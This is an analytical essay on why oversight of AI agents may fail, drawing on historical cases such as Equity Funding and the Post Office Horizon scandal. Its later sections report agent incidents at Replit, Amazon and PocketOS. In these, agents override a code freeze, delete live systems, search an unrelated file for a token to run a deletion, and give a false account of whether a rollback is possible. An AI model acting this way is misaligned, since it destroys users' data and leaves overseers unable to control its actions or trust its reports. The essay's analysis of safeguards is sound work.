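Equity Funding, a Los Angeles company that sold mutual fund shares together with life insurance, collapsed in April 1973. At the end of 1972, its insurance subsidiary listed policies worth $3.2 billion, of which about $2.1 billion were fictitious. The subsidiary sold many of the invented policies to other insurers, then invented more to raise cash for the premiums it owed on them. The press called this a computer fraud, and people still cite it as an example of what happens when auditors don't examine computers.

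The *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) disagreed, calling "computer-assisted fraud" a more accurate description. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had asked the committee whether auditing standards needed to change. Employees had carried out the main deceptions by writing false entries in the company's accounts. They then used the computer to help produce the supporting detail, which would have taken an enormous amount of clerical work by hand.

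Grosman (1976), in *How to Audit a Known Fraud*, reached a similar conclusion. The court had appointed his firm, Touche Ross, to audit what remained of the company. He found that until at least 1969 the basic fraud had required one accounting entry a month or a quarter, and no computer. Even later, it involved no unusual programming.

The best evidence for the popular version of the story is a list of customers' loans that employees printed by computer during the audit for 1972. About 61% of the total that customers supposedly owed the company was fictitious, so employees repeated the genuine loans until the list added up to the right amount. To hide the repetition, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. If the auditors chose the same loan twice, employees gave them either a forged file or the file of a different loan with the same balance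 and the same last three digits in its number. An auditor would probably have been suspicious of a handwritten ledger with no names in it. Perhaps a printout seemed more trustworthy, or the auditors were careless.

The auditors could have discovered the trick without understanding computers. According to the AICPA committee, auditors normally have the list prepared under their own control, with names and full account numbers, compare the total with the company's main accounts, and write to a sample of borrowers. The committee believed that customary procedures, "properly applied", would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that expertise in auditing computers was not essential.

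Other parts of the deception had little to do with computers. Employees rented an office in Chicago under a name very similar to a real bank's, so that they could receive the auditors' letter of inquiry there and confirm that $24 million of nonexistent bonds were safe. No letter came for several days because the auditors had forgotten to mail it, and the employees feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank.

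The committee had an interest in finding the standards adequate, because the fault then lay with whoever had applied them and the profession did not have to change much. A jury had convicted three accountants over Equity Funding in May 1975. The committee also admitted that customary procedures might not have exposed some of the false assets, because those assets involved foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled. Grosman was an accountant too, but his firm had spent months going through the records, and he had less reason to defend the previous auditors.

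The main mistake was therefore trusting the company's managers and documents, which weakened ordinary checks such as writing to borrowers and banks. The fraud lasted at least nine years and ended when a disgruntled former employee talked to a securities analyst.

Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, asked accounting firms whether the scandal had changed how they audited computer-based accounts. Of the 105 that gave usable answers in November 1973, 3% had made formal changes and 42% had only exchanged informal suggestions and comments. If the AICPA committee was right, the firms had little to change in that area, so these figures don't necessarily show that the profession was slow to learn about computers. A new computer-auditing department would then have been a response to the fraud as newspapers described it.

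### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, innocent people went to prison because of a mistaken belief in a computer's records. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make their cash and stock match the totals that Horizon calculated. If there was a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

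Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly phoned the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for the money. In 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay about £26,000, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

His case was civil. In the criminal cases, the court should have been an especially strong check because the prosecution has to prove guilt, but a change in the law had weakened it. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended removing the requirement, partly because it was hard to meet for complicated systems. The commission endorsed the view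 that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament agreed, and the requirement ended in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

GAO's figures from 1976 already gave some reason to doubt the commission's view. Auditors reported software faults 65 times and data faults 49 times, and many of the software faults were not obvious until the auditors looked for them. The count doesn't measure how common each kind of error was, but it doesn't suggest that software faults were rare or easy to notice.

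Because of the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, had most of the relevant records. In a case brought by more than 500 claimants, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more with a special law in May 2024, about 25 years after the first branches began using the system.

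Mistaken beliefs about computers explain only part of the Horizon convictions. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Judges and juries may sincerely have believed that the records were right, but the Post Office had reasons to doubt them, and it had money and a reputation to protect. A more accurate idea of computers in the courtroom would probably have prevented some convictions, but it would not have made the Post Office disclose what it knew.

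Parliament cleared the subpostmasters without abolishing the presumption. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked lawyers, computer specialists and others how the law should treat evidence that software produces. One difficulty is deciding which records need extra proof. A rule that covered every text message and breathalyzer reading could slow thousands of cases in which nobody seriously doubts the machine.

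### What consultants thought Lotus Notes was

In most of these cases, people's beliefs have to be inferred from what they did. Orlikowski's interviews at the consulting firm that bought Lotus Notes are more direct evidence, because the consultants themselves compared Notes to email and spreadsheets. In her 1992 account, this comparison led them to overlook what was new about Notes, the ability to share knowledge across the firm. She recorded no failed check, and her fieldwork ended too soon to show how long the consultants took to change their minds.

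Orlikowski also described incentives that discouraged consultants from learning Notes and sharing their expertise through it. The firm expected consultants to charge their hours to clients, and they could not charge for time spent learning Notes. They were also competing for promotion, so sharing expertise in a database might help a rival. A consultant who fully understood Notes could therefore have had good reasons to use it only for email, and the firm would have seen the same behavior from one who thought email was all it could do.

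## What failures would this history lead us to expect from AI agents?

The history of motors, payment programs and Horizon suggests six places where the oversight of AI agents is likely to fail. This list is the reference's own, not one proposed by a historian or auditor. It isn't a real forecast, because it dates from December 2026, when many failures of AI agents were already public, and anyone who knows what went wrong can pick out the parts of history that match. As a partial safeguard, the table gives, for each expectation, an observation that would count against it.

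| Expectation | Historical source | Predicted gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take a person's place and access, and existing checks stop working | Mills put motors where steam engines had stood; agencies supervised programs that paid people like programs that printed reports | The agent can do whatever the employee could, but the real safeguard was the employee's habits | Most agents that did harm had their own accounts, with permissions that somebody had chosen for an agent |
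| Firms check results and not the steps behind them | Auditors compared a computer's inputs and outputs without examining the program | An agent takes a harmful step on the way to a result that looks right | Reviewers who see only results catch about as many failures as reviewers who also see the steps |
| The technical department is responsible, and no business owner supervises | Managers left the controls on computer systems to data-processing staff | Nobody who knows the work asks whether the agent's decisions make sense | Failures last as long where a business manager is in charge of the agent as where nobody is |
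| Volume outruns review | Federal computers took more than 1.7 billion unreviewed actions a year | Small errors repeat below the level at which anyone looks, or reviewers approve work they haven't read | Reviewers catch the same proportion of errors as the agent's workload grows |
| People believe the machine's own account | Courts believed Horizon's totals over the subpostmasters | The agent's report is the only evidence that it did the work properly | Deployers usually compare the report with an independent record before relying on it |
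| Controls arrive after losses | Federal agencies still had no separate rules for automated decisions in 1976 | A firm adds an available safeguard only after an agent has done damage | Most firms had the relevant safeguards before any of their agents did serious harm |

Some of these expectations are much easier to satisfy than others. Incident reports usually end with a fix, so a collection of them will show firms adding controls after losses, even if most firms add them earlier. A fair test would have to include firms that have never had an incident. The electrical history is evidence against the expectation that controls follow losses, because common wiring rules came early.

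An agent can produce more work than a firm's staff can read, even if the firm understands agents perfectly. Unreviewed work would therefore be weak evidence that the firm had mistaken ideas about AI, unless the firm also believed that its reviewers were keeping up.

A pattern across firms would be better evidence than a count of failures that ideas about agents cause the gaps in oversight. We would expect firms that think of an agent as ordinary software to tend to leave it to the technical department and check only its results. Firms that think of it as an employee would tend to give it a manager, but also the access an employee would have. If both kinds of firm had the same gaps in the same proportions, their ideas about agents would probably not be the cause.

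The list is also selective. It omits bad data, the most common fault in GAO's count of faults in federal programs, because bad data causes errors but doesn't explain why nobody catches them. Most of the computing evidence also comes from auditors and courts that were looking for failures, so it rarely covers payroll programs that worked.

The histories also include no case of a program that was refused permission and looked for another way in. The Army's computer shipped radioactive parts because their records carried the wrong code, and it had no goal that would lead it to look for a way around the check. If the worst agent failures turn out to involve getting past properly set restrictions, all six expectations could be correct and still leave out the most important failures.

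### Did electricity and computers have much in common?

Economists argued about the comparison between electricity and computers long before anyone applied it to AI agents. In 2000, David tried to rebut sceptics who thought the two technologies had spread in quite different ways.

One objection was that computers had spread much faster than electric motors. On the broadest measure, electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive, while computers took 18 years to make the same climb as a share of the services businesses got from their equipment. David replied that the secondary motors on the factory floor were a better comparison. Their share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, nearly the same as the 26.4% a year by which computers' share grew from 1979 to 1997.

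The match is less exact than it looks. The estimates David used for computers stop in 1992, at 18.4%, and he extended them to 1997 by assuming that the slower growth of 1990 to 1992 had continued. Over the years with actual estimates, growth was about 31% a year. The computer figures also adjust for improvements in quality, while the figures for motors count only horsepower. Computers probably spread faster, but not by enough to make the comparison absurd.

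The economist Jack Triplett objected that the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity. David cited an estimate that computer services became 7.9% cheaper each year between 1987 and 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. He admitted that comparing six years with half a century was peculiar. But when he chose an equally early period for electricity, its price had fallen far more slowly than that of computer services, and he found similar rates only in the following decades. Triplett seems to have the stronger argument.

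David's more persuasive reply was that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything around the new machine, not on prices. An article published by the IMF (2025) makes a similar point about three technologies. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computing required changes in how firms handled administration. Oversight is one of the things around the machine, so the six expectations depend on this part of the comparison.

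David also warned that similar growth rates may be a coincidence, and that nobody can infer the future path of one technology from the path of another. We can therefore use the history to decide where to look for oversight gaps, but not to predict how many years firms will take to close them.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that inventing a better AI method, building a product from it, and getting people and organizations to adopt the product all take time, and that each stage has its own speed limit.

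Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that they don't expect AI to stop improving, but think its effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious.

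In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. We can infer little about agents from these figures because they cover generative AI in general. More recently, Lee Vinsel told a roundtable at a historians' meeting that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

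Critics dispute the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are slow. According to *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, the effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. This seems right, because even a technology quite unlike electricity could have slow effects in its first years while companies rewrote their procedures.

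The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including manage other AIs. None of the computers in the historical cases could judge whether another computer's decisions were sensible. If AI systems can do that well, review can grow as fast as the work, and the volume of work may not exceed what can be reviewed, as the history would lead us to expect. The deployer would then have a smaller job, though not necessarily an easier one, of finding out whether the supervising AI was any good.

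In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They support serious reform of institutions rather than waiting.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to remain in control of AI, and they don't think this requires a scientific breakthrough. But giving an agent its own account, keeping a usable log and finding a manager to read it are also organizational changes, which they expect to be slow. A firm might connect an agent to its accounts in a week but take two years to rewrite its approval rules, and that delay would cause a gap in oversight.

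Firms may be slower to use agents where mistakes are expensive, and Narayanan and Kapoor do analyze highly consequential tasks separately from others. But this caution would help only if firms could tell beforehand which tasks were consequential. Few people would think to delay using an agent to pay invoices for restaurant equipment, because the task doesn't look as consequential as running a power station.

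### Why failures can come before the gains

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI's economic effects hardly overlaps with their argument about its safety. A reader can accept one and reject the other. We should separate the lags in the historical cases in the same way.

National productivity rises only after many firms have adopted a technology and reorganized their work around it, but an oversight gap can cause damage at the first firm to connect an agent, on the first day. The period before a firm reorganizes may even be the most dangerous, because the agent is already doing the work while the firm still relies on its old arrangements to check it.

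The two lags had different lengths in the past. Electrical safety rules came more than twenty years before the surge in factory productivity. With computers, expensive mistakes came well before economists could find the benefits. Federal programs were paying out billions of dollars without review by 1976, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, in a line David quotes, that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

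One reason for the difference may be who lost money. The insurers who backed electrical safety rules also paid for the fires. Subpostmasters paid for Horizon's false shortfalls, and the money went to the Post Office, which was in a much better position to investigate. If AI agents' mistakes mainly cost customers or suppliers money, deployers may be slow to notice gaps in oversight that they would find quickly if they paid for the mistakes themselves.

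Delay is also harder to justify in oversight than it was in electrification. A factory owner with a sound steam engine could sensibly wait for cheaper power and better motors. A firm with an oversight gap believes its check already works, so it isn't waiting for anything better.

### Judgment and the limits of sampling

When a federal program of the 1970s had a wrong rule, its mistakes were all alike, which made them fairly easy to find once somebody looked. An agent uses judgment from case to case, so its mistakes may be rarer and less alike.

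The difference greatly affects random checks. If an error occurs in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The VA's auditors found a code missing from about 18% of the forms they tested. At that rate, a sample of ten forms has an 87% chance of including an example. Now suppose that an agent makes a mistake only when a supplier has changed its layout, split a delivery and already received a deposit, and that this combination occurs once in 500 invoices. A sample of ten has a 2% chance of including one. Somebody would have to read about 1,150 invoices for a 90% chance.

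So the random sampling that worked well for the Social Security Administration would need to cover many more cases for an agent, or focus on unusual ones. An agent's clean record on a small sample is also weak evidence that it is reliable. But judgment can prevent errors that fixed rules can't. An agent might have noticed that a veteran's form lacked a code and asked about it.

### Adoption is faster, at least to begin with

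Putting a motor on every machine often meant buying new tools or even a new building, but a firm can start using an agent in software it already owns. The time between the first trials and widespread use is therefore much shorter, so auditors, insurers and the trade press have less time to learn what goes wrong.

People can have access to a technology without using it, though. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Their use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are slow to adopt new abilities. It also shows that a vendor can change what its customers use without their having to decide anything, which an electric company could not do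 with the motors in a factory.

### When a correct idea goes out of date

The electrical and computing cases mostly concern people who were slow to form an accurate idea of a new technology. An organization's idea of its AI agents can start out accurate and become wrong within months, because the agents change.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this change with a measure called the *time horizon*. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task it gives a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was now doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely in software.

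If a firm reviews its rules for agents once a year, the agents' time horizon would roughly triple between reviews with a doubling time of 7 months (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3), and grow tenfold with a doubling time of 3.6 months (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The most frequent federal audits of the 1970s were two years apart. If the recent 3.6-month trend continued, the time horizon would grow a hundredfold between such audits.

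People who follow AI for a living have trouble keeping up with it, and the finance manager of a wholesaler is unlikely to do better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a forecast she made on January 14, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours. Her central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March 5, a new model had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

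These figures are a poor guide to what an agent can do in a particular firm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

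The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A deployer can therefore be fairly sure that its idea of what an agent can do is going out of date, but it can't tell by how much for its own work.

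An outdated idea of AI may only make a firm too cautious, but it is more dangerous when a safeguard depends on the agent being unable to do something. Suppose the wholesaler's supplier register can be edited only through an awkward old program. The firm tests its agent, finds that it can't operate the program, and sensibly decides not to add a separate lock. Six months later, the vendor replaces the model behind the agent. The new model can operate the program easily, so the register is no longer protected, even though nobody at the firm has changed anything.

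The firm in this example understood its agent correctly when it made the decision. Neither motors nor Horizon is a good precedent for this case. The firm needed to repeat its test after the upgrade, whereas a firm that misunderstands agents needs a better idea of what they are. Incident reports can help distinguish the two problems only if they record what the firm believed about the agent and when the model last changed.

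## What happened when firms gave agents the access of the people who ran them?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents, which write and run software, deleted a software investor's live database, the running environment of an Amazon service, and the records of a company that serves car rental firms. The people involved had a written freeze on changes, a rule requiring a second engineer's approval, and a list of forbidden commands, but none of these prevented the deletions. A fourth story, about a Swedish television series, spread widely in October 2026 but probably did not involve an agent.

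### Instructions and permissions

People use instructions to ask an agent to do something or not to do it. Permissions determine what the systems around the agent will let it do. Suppose a manager tells an agent "do not change the customer database", but the agent's account has permission to change it. The database is then safe only if the agent considers the instruction, recognizes that it applies to the step it is about to take, and follows it. If the account can only read the database, the database software blocks any change, regardless of what the agent decides.

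Firms manage employees largely through instructions. An engineer may have the power to delete a live system because someone has to do so every few years. Her employer relies on her judgment not to use that power the rest of the time, much as the invented wholesaler relied on Dana to phone its suppliers.

Language models follow most instructions too, which makes the difference easy to overlook. But an agent may take thousands of steps a week. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a prohibition would help an agent with its task 2,000 times a year, and that the agent obeys the prohibition 99.9% of those times. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. That risk might be tolerable for a rule about the format of a report, but not for one that protects the only copy of the accounts.

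### The freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing Replit's online service, in which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. According to Fortune (2025), he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. The agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database.

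Software teams often declare a freeze before a holiday or a big launch. Engineers stop submitting changes, and someone may also switch off the system that releases them. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent to stop, and the agent kept the same access to the live database.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands, panicked when database queries came back empty, and violated an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) quote its admission that it acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Since the agent could describe the freeze, unclear instructions were probably not the problem.

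Lemkin posted that the agent had then told him, wrongly, that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. He tried the rollback himself, and it worked. Had he relied on the agent's account, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was still there.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began automatically separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. An agent that can reach only a development database can't change customers' data, even if it ignores a freeze. The speed of the change suggests that the safeguard would not have been hard to build before the deletion.

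In his complaint, Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and then asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders". People don't normally give orders to a tool. He called the agent a tool but relied on it as if it were an employee, so it may be difficult to sort deployers neatly into those who see agents as software and those who see them as employees.

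The Replit case also fits poorly with the expectation that agents do harm by taking over a person's access, because Lemkin did not lend the agent an employee's login. The agent's access seems to have come with the product, so the vendor had set the permissions, and they were still too wide. Lemkin was also one man trying out a service, so his freeze is weak evidence about how organizations supervise agents.

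### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other companies. In July 2025 Amazon launched a coding agent called Kiro, which it sells by subscription and uses itself. Managers set a goal of 80% weekly use among employees and closely tracked their use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

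The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running programs and settings that made up the service.

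The plan could have made sense on a test system, which engineers often delete and rebuild because that can be quicker than finding the fault. But on a live system, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished.

At Amazon, a second person normally had to approve such a change. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second approval. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and "bypassed" the two-person sign-off. "Bypassed" could suggest that the agent found a way around the requirement, but in the Financial Times account the requirement did not apply to these engineers. That account describes a more ordinary failure and fits better with what Amazon has said.

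Amazon rejected the newspaper's interpretation in an unusually sharp public statement. It said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Somebody had wrongly configured an AWS *role*, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing the commands by hand. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

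Amazon had other points in its favor. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless a user configures it otherwise. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The newspaper also described a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

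Much of this reply is convincing. Losing a spending report for half a day in one region is minor. Serious outages also happen without AI. In October 2025, a bug in ordinary automation software had caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. And a role with overly broad permissions is dangerous whether a person or an AI agent holds it.

The risk depends both on what a role allows and on how likely its holder is to use that power. Amazon's claim that the same thing could have happened with any tool addresses only what the role allowed. An engineer with a small fault to fix in a live service would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment, or at least mention it to someone. If an agent is more willing to delete it, a role that had been a slight hazard for years becomes a serious one when the engineer starts using the agent. Amazon also said it had seen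 no difference in the rate of mistakes, which is relevant here, but its statement gives no figures.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's explanation concerns the permissions and the Financial Times focused on the agent that used them.

Neither account explains what happened to Kiro's request for authorization. Somebody may have switched it off, or approved the plan without thinking about it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that the request was switched off but doesn't prove it.

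Afterwards Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It said it did this because it tries to learn from every incident, not because this one was large. According to The Decoder, adding safeguards only after the incident is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. This criticism seems unfair, since a company that discovers a faulty role has good reason to add a review whether a person or an agent was using it. The review covers all production access, which suggests that Amazon thought the gap affected people as well.

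With the phrase "broader permissions than expected", Amazon concedes that someone at the company had a false belief about an engineer's role. To show that a mistaken idea of AI caused the gap, we would need evidence that AWS gave Kiro the engineer's permissions because it thought of Kiro as part of the engineer. The Financial Times's sources come close to saying this, but Amazon doesn't discuss it in its statement. Perhaps nobody had a particular idea of what Kiro was, and running it under the engineer's role was just the quickest way to meet the target for weekly use.

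### How a two-person rule can lapse

Software teams usually enforce a two-person rule through accounts. When an engineer proposes a change, the system records her account as the author's and holds the change until a different account approves it. The rule is meant to have two people think about the change, but the system can only check that two accounts were used. This works fairly well as long as the person behind each account does her own work.

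Suppose an engineer called Priya asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent proposes a change under her account. Her colleague Tom approves it. The log shows that two people were involved, but Priya may never have read the change, and Tom may have read it quickly because he trusts Priya to be careful. The change would then satisfy the two-person rule even though only Tom had read it.

Giving the agent its own account solves part of the problem, because Tom can then see who wrote the change. But it also lets Priya approve the agent's change herself, so the system counts two accounts when only one person has looked. The firm would need to require the second approval to come from someone other than the person who set the task. Nobody had to state this when the author was always a person.

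Exemptions cause a different problem. Some engineers can change live systems without a second approval so that they can respond to emergencies. Firms give this exemption to people they trust to use it rarely, but the system attaches it to the account, so any program that runs under the account gets it too. Kiro's case looks most like this one, because the engineers reportedly needed no second approval.

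Engineers have run programs under their own accounts for decades. Treating the program as an extension of the operator makes sense for an ordinary script, because its steps are written before it starts and the engineer who runs it has, at least in principle, already decided on all of them. An agent chooses its steps after the engineer has handed over her account. A firm that thinks of an agent as a kind of script could easily miss this difference, and that is the most plausible way for a mistaken idea of AI to disable a two-person rule. Haste could also disable the rule, since setting up a separate account with suitable limits takes longer than using an existing one.

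Firms also make this choice before anyone knows what will go wrong. Wang and colleagues analyzed 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can do when an agent fails depends on how much it completes between the points where a person is involved. The deployer decides how much that is when it sets up the agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when the data was still missing and he had already contacted lawyers. It is excellent evidence of what PocketOS believed, but less reliable about how its suppliers had behaved.

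The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a test copy of the software. It ran into mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. For that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

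Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups seemed to have been lost with it, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

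PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend rather than three months of records, a better outcome than the early reports suggested. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps a further set of backups at another site for disasters. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

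Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned him it could do anything else, and that every Railway token had power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered four kinds of access and that this token had the broadest, account-scoped access, which covered everything in the customer's account. A narrower token could have been limited to one project or to one environment within it. Railway (2026) likewise describes a long-lived, account-scoped token that the agent found on a developer's machine.

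Railway is probably right that narrower tokens existed, since it was describing its own product. But Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Crane's complaint is also partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token can act, such as within one project, but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the database in it. Only the fourth kind of token, designed for outside applications, let a customer grant specific permissions.

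Apart from the token, PocketOS had relied on written rules. The agent later quoted one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting storage at a cloud company. A sensible employee would realize that deleting a database was even less acceptable, but whoever writes a prohibition still has to foresee the dangerous action or trust the reader to extend the rule to it. A token that can't delete anything would block the deletion even if the writer hadn't foreseen it and the agent hadn't extended the rule.

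Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane took this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious. It notes that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents sometimes write what will please the user. The command sent to Railway is much better evidence of what happened than this reply, and the agent's explanation of why it happened may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's report on the rollback.

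PocketOS evidently held at least two false beliefs, one about Railway's token and one about the agent. Crane writes that if PocketOS had known what the token could do, "we would never have stored it." He also stresses that PocketOS used the most capable model it could buy, gave it explicit safety rules, and did what the vendors tell developers to do. He seems to have expected a better model to be safer. By the time he wrote the post, he had changed his mind about the rules. He called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wanted the limits built into tokens and cloud services.

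The token was in a file that a person could also have opened. Presumably nobody at PocketOS had ever searched an unrelated file for a password to finish a routine staging job, so leaving the token there had seemed harmless. This fits the expectation that employees' habits were the real safeguard. The agent's search, however, has no counterpart in the histories of motors and payment programs. The token was valid and Railway's system accepted it, so the agent did not break through a properly set restriction. But a deployer that imagined the agent as a conventional program, or as a conscientious junior developer, would have had little reason to expect the search.

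### An undo button for people

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by the same author, describes how Railway guarded against accidental deletion by customers who used its dashboard, the web page for managing their systems. Only an administrator could make a destructive change, and they had to pass a two-factor check, such as entering a code from a phone, if their account had one set up. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, so anyone who had clicked the wrong button could undo the deletion in that time.

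Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that when a program proved its identity and gave a command through the API, Railway had always carried it out. Customers' deployment scripts depended on that. This was reasonable when the commands came from scripts that somebody had written and tested. Agents also use the API, but they make the kind of mistake that the dashboard's safeguards were meant to catch.

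An existing check stayed the same here while the user changed, and the vendor had this gap as well as the deployer. Ten minutes after he discovered the loss, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Cooper apparently thought something would have prevented the deletion, although Railway's own documentation for the command warned that deletion was permanent.

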